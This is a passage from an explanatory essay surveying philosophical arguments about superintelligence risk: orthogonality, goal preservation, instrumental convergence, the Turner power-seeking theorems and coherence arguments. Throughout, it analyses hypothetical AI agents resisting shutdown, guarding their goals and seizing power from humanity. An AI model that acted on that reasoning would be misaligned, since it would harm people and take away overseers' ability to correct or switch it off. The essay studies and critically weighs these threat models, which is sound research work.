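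Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. Programs that play chess and Go already have superhuman instrumental intelligence within their games, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it infers that it could win more games if it had more electricity and computing power and there were nobody left to switch it off. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer has gone outside the frame of its original problem. They regard the ability to move between narrower and wider frames as an important feature of general intelligence.

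People routinely reconsider what they are trying to achieve. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to have fun, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, whereas the general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

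The comparison doesn't entirely support their case. The general changes frames constantly but never has to ask whether the war is worth winning. A machine could likewise change frames while keeping its final goal fixed. The adult at the chessboard is a better example of someone setting a goal aside, but winning may only have been a means to an enjoyable afternoon.

### Which thoughts are open to a Go program?

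Müller and Cannon develop the objection with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++, a Go player with superhuman instrumental intelligence. On the standard view, as they understand it, the program could work out that it can win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. It could also realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that dominating the world or killing all humans would improve its chances.

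They list ten other thoughts that the program would have to be incapable of. For example, it could not think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, that stabbing people hurts them and is therefore something to avoid, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They ask why a program that can work out what is relevant to its goal would stop before realising that reflecting on the goal is relevant too, and write that "the line seems to be arbitrary".

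Müller and Cannon consider two ways to justify such a line. A defender of the standard argument could adopt relativism and say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for reflection to reveal. Müller and Cannon reply that human extinction would then be a "risk" only by the defender's own standards, and that nobody who makes the argument has stated or justified this assumption. Alternatively, the defender could say that the machine would recognise the right goal but have no motivation to pursue it. They grant that this may be possible but want a substantial argument for it. They also think it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

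Häggström regards their description of relativism as a straw man. He is highly sceptical about objective moral truth, yet he debates ethical positions almost daily. Somebody can want humanity to survive and try to persuade others to want the same without believing that there is an objective moral fact about it.

### Understanding a moral claim and caring about it

Häggström's main reply is that "accessible" is ambiguous. It could mean that the program can consider whether a thought is true, or that it can also conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, so AlphaGo+++ can consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them.

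The program's answer will depend on what "better" means. If it means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim is false when everything else is equal, and an intelligent program will reject it as a factual error. If it means "more in keeping with the Ten Commandments", the program can agree and carry on as before, because its goal is to win at Go, not to follow the Ten Commandments.

On this account the line is not arbitrary, because the program acts only on thoughts that bear on its chance of winning. That is why it acts on the thought about being switched off and does nothing about the one on promises. Dung similarly argues that a superintelligence might be the best in the world at answering moral questions and writing ethics papers, and still have no motive to do what it morally ought to.

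This distinction also limits a recent objection to older stories about AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we need a reason to assume a superintelligence would have a primitive grasp of morality or of human instructions. It points to language models, which show consistently high moral understanding and are therefore less likely to exploit a badly worded request. This objection counts against stories in which a machine misunderstands its instructions, but not against those in which it understands them and pursues a different goal.

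Häggström concludes that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, because he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. On this view, instrumental intelligence is very broad and includes the ability to change frames. The standard argument can then use "intelligence" in one sense throughout. Its premises become that a machine with enormous skill at finding ways to achieve goals, in many domains, could escape human control, and that this skill is compatible with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation does not apply to this version, but they can still deny that such broad skill is compatible with almost any goal.

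Human beings are a difficult case for Häggström, because they have broad skills and do seem to change their final goals. He suggests that this flexibility comes from confusion about what we want, and he likens a single-minded machine to a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. The comparison assumes that having a clear and fixed goal is a form of insight. Häggström also allows that people may not have final goals at all.

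Dung explains the difference in two other ways. Our final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. Or the final goals of AI systems might come from a process separate from their reasoning. In reinforcement learning, for example, developers can choose almost any measure of reward and train a system to excel at earning it. Dung leaves open whether every such reward could produce the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence, and whether the point holds for systems trained by other methods.

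When Müller and Cannon discussed their paper with readers online, several readers made the same distinction between considering a claim and acting on it. One added that a machine busy with Go might not reflect on ethics until long after it had destroyed all life. The same reader objected that the paper says superintelligent AI "would" be out of control, when most people who worry about it say only that it could be. Müller and Cannon agreed that this was important and might change the structure of the argument. They also acknowledged that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, or of whether some goals must stay fixed for an agent to judge anything.

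### Why would an agent keep its goal?

That last question is central to Häggström's case. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, because the definition of superintelligence requires that ability. He also accepts that it would act on any new goal, because a machine's goal is by definition what its actions aim at. He is unsure how often it would reflect, but he thinks it would rarely change its goal, because it would have to judge the change by the goal it already had.

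The paperclip machine deciding what to do with the woodland could also consider whether to start valuing trees instead. If it keeps its goal, it will build the large factory and make 9 million paperclips, whereas if it switches, it will leave the land alone and make none. It judges the switch by its present goal, so it will reject it. Switching would come out ahead only if the machine judged by the number of trees, but then it would already value trees. Bostrom calls the resulting tendency goal-content integrity and considers it in a sense more fundamental than self-preservation, because a program that can copy itself may accept the loss of one copy as long as something with the same goal carries on.

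The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer is consistent, but it makes the claim about paperclip maximisers true by definition and does not show that the machines people build will have goals of that kind.

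Even a pure paperclip maximiser would sometimes change its goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures it and orders it to make preserving ecosystems its goal. The captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine obeys, and will otherwise destroy the machine and every paperclip the captor can find. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. Bostrom gives less dramatic examples. An agent might adopt keeping its word as a final goal so that others will trust it, or delete part of a goal that takes up memory and hardly ever matters.

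Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more basic challenge in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to its goals. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day as planned and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. They conclude that she never fails to pursue a goal that she has at the time.

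A critic replied that Marian's mistake is deciding not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows her choice will prevent it. Which side is more convincing depends on how Marian evaluates the future. Suppose a machine makes ten paperclips today. Tonight it can keep its goal and make ten more tomorrow, or switch goals and make ten cakes tomorrow. If it judges both days by its present goal, keeping the goal scores 20 and switching scores 10. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, both options score 20, so it has no reason to prefer either.

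Neither way of evaluating the future is more intelligent than the other, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will protect its goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the usual argument as applying to an agent that is purely fixated on maximising its utility function and can foresee that an action would change that function. An agent of the other kind would not be especially safe. Another critic points out that it would want to give itself very easy goals, so it might not be very useful either, and developers would have a reason to avoid building it. One of the paper's authors agrees that there may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals, and says the paper does not predict what machines will do.

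### Could moral knowledge change the goal?

Häggström thinks his reply to Lindenfors would fail if three philosophical claims were all true. Moral realism holds that there are objective moral truths. Moral cognitivism, as he uses the term, holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them. Moral internalism holds that an agent who knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it is true, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser will discover that its goal is wrong and give it up. He admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

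These claims have substantial support among specialists. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, which Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. The share that favours both could be between about 7 and 41 per cent, and would be about 27 per cent if the two opinions were unrelated. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would put the overlap below that.

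Many internalists also hold a weaker view than Häggström's Tall Order requires. They may say that a moral judgement motivates psychologically normal people, or that other motives can outweigh this motivation. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and its desire for paperclips might outweigh any moral motivation it has.

Dung argues that even strong internalism, the view that a genuine moral judgement brings some motivation with it, would not protect us. Strong internalists accept that a professor of ethics could be an amoralist, someone who can explain perfectly well what morality requires but feels no inclination to do it. They deny only that the professor's statements are genuine moral judgements. By the same reasoning, a machine could say "killing is wrong" and then turn everybody into paperclips, and strong internalists would deny only that it had made a genuine moral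 judgement.

A defender of the Tall Order could answer that a machine incapable of genuine moral judgement doesn't know the moral truth, and so isn't superintelligent in every domain. That might settle how we should use the word "superintelligent", but the machine would be no less dangerous. To show that such a machine could not exist, the defender would need to prove that an agent without moral motivation must also be bad at something that matters in a conflict, such as science or strategy. Railton's suggestion about learning is a claim of this kind, although he presents it as a hypothesis about how minds usually develop.

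Even a moral superintelligence might not save humanity. According to Häggström, Bostrom's 2014 book considers the possibility that the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on this morality would have reason to rearrange all available matter into the form that produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximise pleasure. Müller and Cannon also see some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not wish to defend it.

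### Between any goal and a single goal

Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but does not claim to have refuted it. He thinks we should give it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. For example, if we put the risk from superintelligence at 20 per cent without the Tall Order, and think there is a 30 per cent chance that the Tall Order is true and would make such machines harmless, the risk falls to 14 per cent. He concludes that superintelligent AI still poses an existential risk, since any probability above zero counts as a risk. That is enough to answer Müller and Cannon, whose version of the argument has the same conclusion, but it leaves the size of the risk open. Häggström's own estimate of around 10 per cent over a century comes from a much longer argument elsewhere.

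Armstrong suggested that the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order are two ends of a range of views about where a machine's goal could finally settle, if the goal can change as the machine reflects. Under the orthogonality thesis, the machine could end up with almost any goal, whereas under the Tall Order it can end up only with the goal that morality prescribes. Häggström adds an intermediate possibility, in which reflection leads to one of a limited number of goals, depending on where the machine started.

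If a superintelligence could settle on any of several stable final goals, a small difference in its starting point could sometimes decide which. Developers could not give it just any lasting goal, but they would not need to specify the right one exactly. They would have to find out which final goals are stable, which of those are good for people, and which starting points lead to them. If no stable goal were good for people, careful design of the starting point would not help. Häggström also mentions that the goal might never settle, in which case even a machine that began with a harmless goal could later acquire a dangerous one.

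## Would a superintelligent agent seek power whatever its goal?

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a machine's behaviour is partly predictable even if its final goal could be almost anything. Whether the goal is to make paperclips, calculate digits of pi or cure cancer, the machine will usually achieve more if nobody switches it off and it has plenty of energy and computing power. Machines with very different final goals may therefore all try to survive and gather resources. The standard argument for existential risk depends on a strong form of this claim, because people need the same resources and can switch the machines off.

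### Bostrom's five goals

Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would make success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different circumstances. He infers that such goals "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He lists five and mentions exceptions to each.

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
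| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | The goal does not extend into the future, or a copy can carry on |
| Goal-content integrity | An agent that keeps its final goal will go on serving it | Others will only trust an agent that changes its goal |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | The agent has reliable advisers, or the improvement costs too much |
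| Technological perfection | The agent gets more out of the same materials | The technology costs more to develop than it is worth |
| Resource acquisition | Matter and energy can serve almost any goal | Rivals already hold the resources, or the agent can't put them to use |

The sea squirt is one exception. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less.

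Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without serious rivals could have reason to keep acquiring resources even if its goal seemed to need few. One that cared only about what happens on its home planet, for example, could still use matter from elsewhere to build defences around the planet and computers that work out better ways to run it. With advanced technology, it would have to build only one successful self-copying space probe, whose descendants would do the remaining work, so even a small benefit could justify the effort.

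Bostrom's paper hardly uses the word "power", but later writers often do, because survival, knowledge, technology and resources all increase what an agent can bring about.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to a catastrophic degree

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
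- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money illustrates the difference between these claims. More money would help most people achieve their goals, and most people work to earn some. Far fewer would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because most people also care about others, fairness and the law. Almost nobody tries to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks most people would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed. The argument he criticises, which Joseph Carlsmith set out in six premises, depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

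In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes a similar distinction between what would be valuable to have and what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would be useful to him, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because he values his time more and would probably fail. He warns that a phrase such as "the machine will have an incentive to gain power" can mean either that power would be useful to the machine or that it would be rational for the machine to pursue it. A writer can easily show the first and then write as if this settled what the machine will do.

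One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire power with far fewer drawbacks than we can. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is already assuming something about the machine's desires. He is only partly right, because the time needed and the risk of failure depend on ability, and both would be lower for a more capable machine. But if the machine cares about harm to people, greater ability would not reduce that drawback.

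The disagreement is then about how little a machine would have to care about human disempowerment to be dangerous. A machine that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea has a goal its makers didn't intend, but it threatens nobody. Thorstad says Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires a machine to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or to value something else so highly that achieving it outweighs the loss. He accepts that training can produce unintended goals. In one experiment, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But he doubts that systems that have learned from text on nearly every subject would go wrong so badly.

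He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, but Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon implies that a machine can understand a moral claim without caring about it.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Several researchers have tried to replace such informal arguments with proofs. The best-known result, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, uses a standard model from reinforcement learning called the Markov decision problem. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone. Each state carries a reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the agent's patience, since a reward t turns away counts for γᵗ times its full value.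 An optimal policy earns the highest discounted total.

In this model, the power of a state is the average amount that an agent could achieve from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total discounted reward of the best policy that starts in state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The fraction in front converts the total into an amount per turn.

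For example, suppose we draw the reward of every state at random between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can never leave, so it receives that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there will choose the better of two draws, which is 2/3 on average. With nine such states to choose from, each at most one step away, the average is 9/10. Having more options raises the agent's power because it can pick the best of them, whatever its reward function turns out to be.

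This doesn't yet tell us what most agents will do, because "most" depends on how likely we think each reward function is. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing these probabilities. They take any reward function, redistribute its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action.

Suppose an agent can settle in any of nine end states if it stays on, and shutdown is a tenth. If the agent cares about its average reward over a very long time, it will go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. Of all the ways to assign ten different rewards to the ten states, exactly one in ten gives shutdown the highest reward. In the rest, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

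The theorem extends this reasoning to more complicated environments. Roughly, if one group of long-run options contains a copy of another group with the states relabelled, at least as many redistributions favour the larger group as favour the smaller. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so an agent that stays on tends to have the larger group. Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the redistributions. For a small environment with three other states where the agent could settle, Turner and Tadepalli raised this to at least three quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They suggest that in Pac-Man, which has a great many possible states, dying immediately would be optimal for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

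The size of the effect depends on the agent's patience. Suppose shutdown brings a reward of 0.6 per turn from the next turn onwards, while staying on brings nothing next turn and 0.9 per turn after that. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, shutdown is worth 5.4 in total and staying on is worth 7.29. With γ at 0.5, shutdown is worth 0.6 and staying on is worth 0.45. The less patient agent would therefore let people switch it off, even though staying on eventually brings more reward per turn.

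The agent's incentive to resist shutdown also depends on how many end states give it the maximum reward. If nine of the ten end states carry a reward of 1 and the tenth carries 0, shutdown is as good as any other state in nine of the ten ways to distribute these rewards. The theorem still holds, since shutdown is never strictly better than staying on, but the agent has a reason to resist only when shutdown is the state with reward 0.

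The best action for achieving a goal can even be one that leads to less power. In one small environment, Turner and colleagues compare an action that leads to a state with power 3/4 with one that leads to a state with power 2/3. When they draw rewards at random, the action that leads to less power is optimal two-thirds of the time.

The model assumes that the agent knows exactly which state it is in and always finds an optimal policy, which leaves out much of what makes the real world difficult. By the model's definition of power, a person has the power to win the lottery, because some policy buys the winning ticket. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the theory to learned policies. The original paper only conjectures that patient agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and states that it does not prove that superintelligent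 machines would seek power.

### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad's first objection is that proving an agent would avoid shutdown does not prove it would try to take over. An agent may want to keep running so that it can save the whales, for example. Power in the theorem is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and the theorem does not imply that using this ability would harm anyone.

A defender can fill this gap by noting that people can switch the agent off, so an agent that wants to avoid shutdown has a reason to stop them. But this leads to catastrophe only if disempowering humanity is the agent's best way to stay on. A machine that people find useful might find it easier to stay on by remaining useful. Gallow adds that removing people could reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

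Thorstad next objects to how the theorem counts options. He imagines that developers replace the shutdown state with a network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent does something like counting sheep. It can move freely within the network but can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 81 states and the agent could otherwise settle in any of the nine from before. If we distribute 90 different rewards at random, the highest is in Dreamland 81 times out of 90, so nine agents in ten should now enter Dreamland and stay there.

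Thorstad thinks this leaves the theorem's defenders with two bad choices. If they accept that agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy remedy for the danger. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, they have to give up the argument from the number of states, because the nine states outside might also be much the same to the agent.

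The second reply is more plausible. A machine that wants paperclips would have no use for any of the 81 states without paperclips. But this conclusion depends on knowing what the machine wants, and the count was supposed to work without that knowledge.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives a reason to expect agents to choose survival that doesn't depend on counting states. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries available to it, where a lottery gives a probability for each possible outcome. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, which is whatever will happen without it. An agent that survives could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others to choose from. Survival therefore leaves the agent no worse off and may leave it better off. If we know nothing about the agent's goal, we should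 think it more likely to choose survival.

Dreamland doesn't defeat this argument, provided the agent could still enter it later. The same reasoning applies to free information, which an agent can always ignore. I. J. Good proved that it never lowers expected utility.

Tarsney acknowledges that the argument is somewhat idealised. Resisting shutdown usually has drawbacks, and real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others. A machine that hides a copy of itself can still act later but may lose the chance to work with people who trust it.

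Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, while the theorem describes what it would do if those values were rearranged. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would describe someone who thinks robbery mildly good and helping terrible, but Thorstad doesn't believe he could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, there are 24 ways to assign the four values, and a crime ranks highest in 18 of them, but this doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He expects the same to be true of a superintelligence that has learned from reasonable, if imperfect, training.

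This is a decisive objection to treating the one-in-ten figure as a probability about a real machine. It doesn't show that the real probability is more favourable, because training can select for dangerous goals as well as harmless ones. A system that developers reward for finishing long projects may do better if it keeps itself running and holds resources in reserve. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

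### What randomly chosen desires predict

Gallow begins by conceding the point about training. He supposes that there is a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we should treat as a random draw from all possible desires. He assigns each way the world could turn out a number for how much Sia would like it. The expected number is the same for every world, and learning the number for one gives us no information about the others. He then asks what follows if Sia always maximises expected utility.

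Gallow proves that in a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is to seize power and the other is to give it up. But he finds three biases in more complicated choices.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can choose between two acts with certain results and a third that leads to either of two other results with equal probability. The third act's expected utility is the average of two randomly drawn utilities, so it is less likely to be very high or very low. If the utilities follow a normal distribution, each certain act is best about 35 per cent of the time and the uncertain act about 30 per cent. This bias could count against a takeover, because its result might depend on how people responded.

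Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. There are three possible results: a with her old desires, b with her old desires, and a with new ones. If each is equally likely to be the one she now likes best, the probability that she keeps her desires is two in three.

Finally, Sia favours acts that allow more choices later. Suppose she sees one prize a day for ten days and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so nine times in ten she will wait. This is the same arithmetic as in the shutdown example. But favouring later choices can lead her to risk death. In Gallow's example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Only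 one plan begins with the safe option, while many begin with roulette. Gallow concludes that, other things being equal, an agent that chooses a whole plan in advance and sticks to it will probably pull the trigger.

He also warns against confusing "more likely than the alternatives" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will pick either. Similarly, a slight bias towards acts that include exterminating humanity would not make extermination probable. He concludes that the biases give at most weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

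The roulette example also shows how strange random desires are. If Sia loves a world with a million paperclips, we have no reason to expect her to like a world with a million and one. If desires were chosen this way, agents that want more of something would be extraordinarily rare. Gallow has a good answer to anyone who claims that instrumental rationality leads to catastrophe without any assumptions about desires. But his results are much less informative about agents with the kind of goal Bostrom discusses, such as making paperclips or calculating pi, because extra matter and energy would clearly help them.

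Even those agents may care about how they reach a goal. Gallow points out that a machine devoted to calculating pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to destroy humanity. Formal models often exclude this possibility by assuming that the agent cares only about the final outcome.

### Helpful compared with what?

To claim that resources would help with almost any goal, we need an account of what it is to promote a goal, Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, but this is incomplete until we say what we are comparing that probability with.

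We can't always compare an action with doing nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will get the job unless he follows up with the department. Doing nothing is the best thing Artie can do for his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin therefore compares each action with a stated alternative, so he can say that doing nothing rather than following up promotes Artie's goal.

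A harmless claim can sound alarming because of the alternative chosen for comparison. For example, almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This is a reason to avoid Brett only if he has nothing else to eat.

Sharadin applies the same test to a superintelligence:

| Comparison | Does it promote almost any goal? | Would it be dangerous for a machine to have this reason? |
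|---|---|---|
| Pursuing extreme resources rather than none | Yes | Only if the machine has no moderate option |
| Pursuing extreme resources rather than moderate ones | No | Yes |

Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Someone who wants to be middle-class would do worse with extreme wealth. If moderate resources are easy to obtain, a machine with a modest goal may never have to choose between extreme resources and none.

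Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world resemble the goal more closely. If a machine's goal is to count every grain of sand, each grain it counts does this, but buying a thousand computers does not. On this account, then, acquiring resources usually doesn't promote an agent's goal. The account can't cover every useful means, since buying petrol helps a driver arrive without making the world more like one in which the driver has arrived. Sharadin notes that its supporters usually combine it with a probabilistic account, and the question of what to compare then arises again.

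Defenders can reply that very few goals are as easy to satisfy as they look. Bostrom's machine, whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips, could keep using resources to check its work, since each check makes success slightly more likely. That reply works if the machine loses nothing by using resources and has no deadline. In one of Gallow's examples, a machine has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and seeking power first would only delay the delivery.

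The stronger reply is about open-ended goals, for which more is always better. Sharadin answers that pursuing extreme resources is different from having them, because an ambitious attempt can fail disastrously. This risk makes the moderate option better for some goals, but not for all. The paperclip maximiser's moderate option was to go on running its factory, but as long as its utility rose with every paperclip, a takeover was the better choice at almost any chance of success.

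Sharadin's other answer is harder to meet. Bostrom's thesis covers almost any goal, so its defenders would have to show that most of the goals a superintelligence might have are open-ended, and nobody has shown this. They can give up that broad claim and argue instead that developers are likely to produce machines with open-ended goals, but this would require evidence about training and commercial demand.

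### When near-total power is within reach

Tarsney doubts that we can use power to predict every choice an agent might face. He proves that any complete ranking of situations by power includes some pair in which an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose the lower-ranked situation. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the other nine equally likely.

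| Agent | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that would be content with any outcome but one chooses the position that better protects it from that outcome, while an agent that would be content with only one outcome chooses the position that makes it more likely. No single ranking of the two positions by power would predict both choices.

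Both agents would choose absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no expected-utility maximiser can do better. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, unless the agent's prospects were already excellent or it had to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most informative about machines with a good chance of gaining almost complete control. If future machines instead live among many others of similar strength, as people do, seeking power will usually be risky and will rule out other things they might want, so the thesis will be of little use in predicting what they would do.

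An agent can sometimes gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. But when agents want different things and refuse to give way, one can be sure of an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Competition over resources is the clearest case. If a machine wants to use all the iron on Earth, it can't do so while people control some of it.

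A machine might also dislike the very act of seeking power, as many people do. Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about the machine's desires, we should consider a liking for power-seeking equally probable, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out. But developers can try to train the dislike into a machine, and if they succeed, its goals will be less random in a way that favours safety.

It is therefore false that a superintelligence would seek catastrophic power whatever its goal, but a conditional version of the claim holds. A machine has a strong reason to take power from people if its goal extends far into the future, if more resources would keep helping, if it gives little weight to what people lose, and if the possible gain justifies the risk of failure. The machine doesn't need to want power for its own sake, and this applies to many different final goals, including trivial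 ones.

If one of these conditions fails, the reason may become much weaker or disappear. The theorems don't show how often real machines would meet all of them. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about, but he doesn't claim that the chance is that high. Gallow thinks researchers should investigate whether future AI systems will have desires and, if so, which ones they are likely to have.

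## Do more capable systems become single-minded maximisers?

The argument that a machine would take over depends on the machine continuing to pursue the same far-reaching goal, because one that drifted from aim to aim would have little use for permanent control over people. A high Legg–Hutter score doesn't show that a machine has a lasting goal, so some writers on AI risk have appealed to decision theory. They argue that a sufficiently capable machine will avoid choices that defeat one another, and that an agent that avoids such choices behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.

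### The coherence argument

The argument starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof that we can treat an agent as an expected-utility maximiser if its preferences satisfy a set of axioms. The usual modern version has four axioms, which apply to preferences over gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes.

| Axiom | What it requires | An agent that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Can't compare a career in law with one in music, even if the law job pays slightly more |
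| Transitivity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C | Has preferences that run in a circle |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, a good enough chance of A makes up for a small risk of C | Always takes B, however small the risk of C |
| Independence | If it prefers A to B, it prefers a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C | Prefers A to B, but reverses this once C is also possible |

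An agent with circular preferences can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose a machine prefers chip A to chip B, chip B to chip C, and chip C to chip A, and will pay £1 for each improvement. It starts with chip A and £100. A trader offers it chip C in exchange for chip A and £1, and it accepts. It then accepts chip B for chip C and £1, and finally chip A for chip B and £1. The machine now has the chip it started with and £97. The trader can repeat the cycle until the money runs out, which is why philosophers call this a money pump. They have devised similar traps for agents that violate completeness or independence.

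Developers have reason to remove such weaknesses from their products, and a machine that could modify itself might remove them too. Omohundro and Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning to predict that advanced AI would resemble an expected-utility maximiser. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace defends a more cautious version, in which the pressure to be coherent pushes machines towards "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely".

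Nobody has proved that advanced machines will satisfy the axioms. Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rely on substantive assumptions. The chip example assumes that the machine judges each trade in isolation, but a machine that remembered the first two payments might refuse the third. Thornley adds that philosophers usually use money pumps to argue that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom, whereas writers on AI safety use them to predict that advanced machines will satisfy it. That prediction needs evidence that the benefits of avoiding money pumps would outweigh the effort.

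### Is it worth being perfectly coherent?

Circular preferences harm an agent only if somebody knows about them, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. Most exploitation uses other methods, such as fraud and threats, which also work against an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom. Developers who want to protect a machine may therefore do better to improve its knowledge of finance than to make its preferences consistent.

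Keeping preferences coherent also takes computation. A thousand options form about 166 million sets of three, and the preferences within any of those sets could be circular. A machine that acts in the real world faces far more than a thousand options. No computer can exactly maximise expected utility over a detailed model of the world.

Organisations can succeed without consistent preferences. Suppose three company directors rank three sites for a factory. Alice prefers Z to X and X to Y, Bob prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and Carol prefers Y to Z and Z to X. Each director is consistent, but the board will vote for X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Many boards decide by majority vote and survive in competitive markets, presumably because such cycles rarely matter or because voting has other advantages.

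There isn't even a proper money pump against agents that violate the continuity axiom. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be odd, but each penny buys a reduction in risk, so the agent doesn't face a certain loss.

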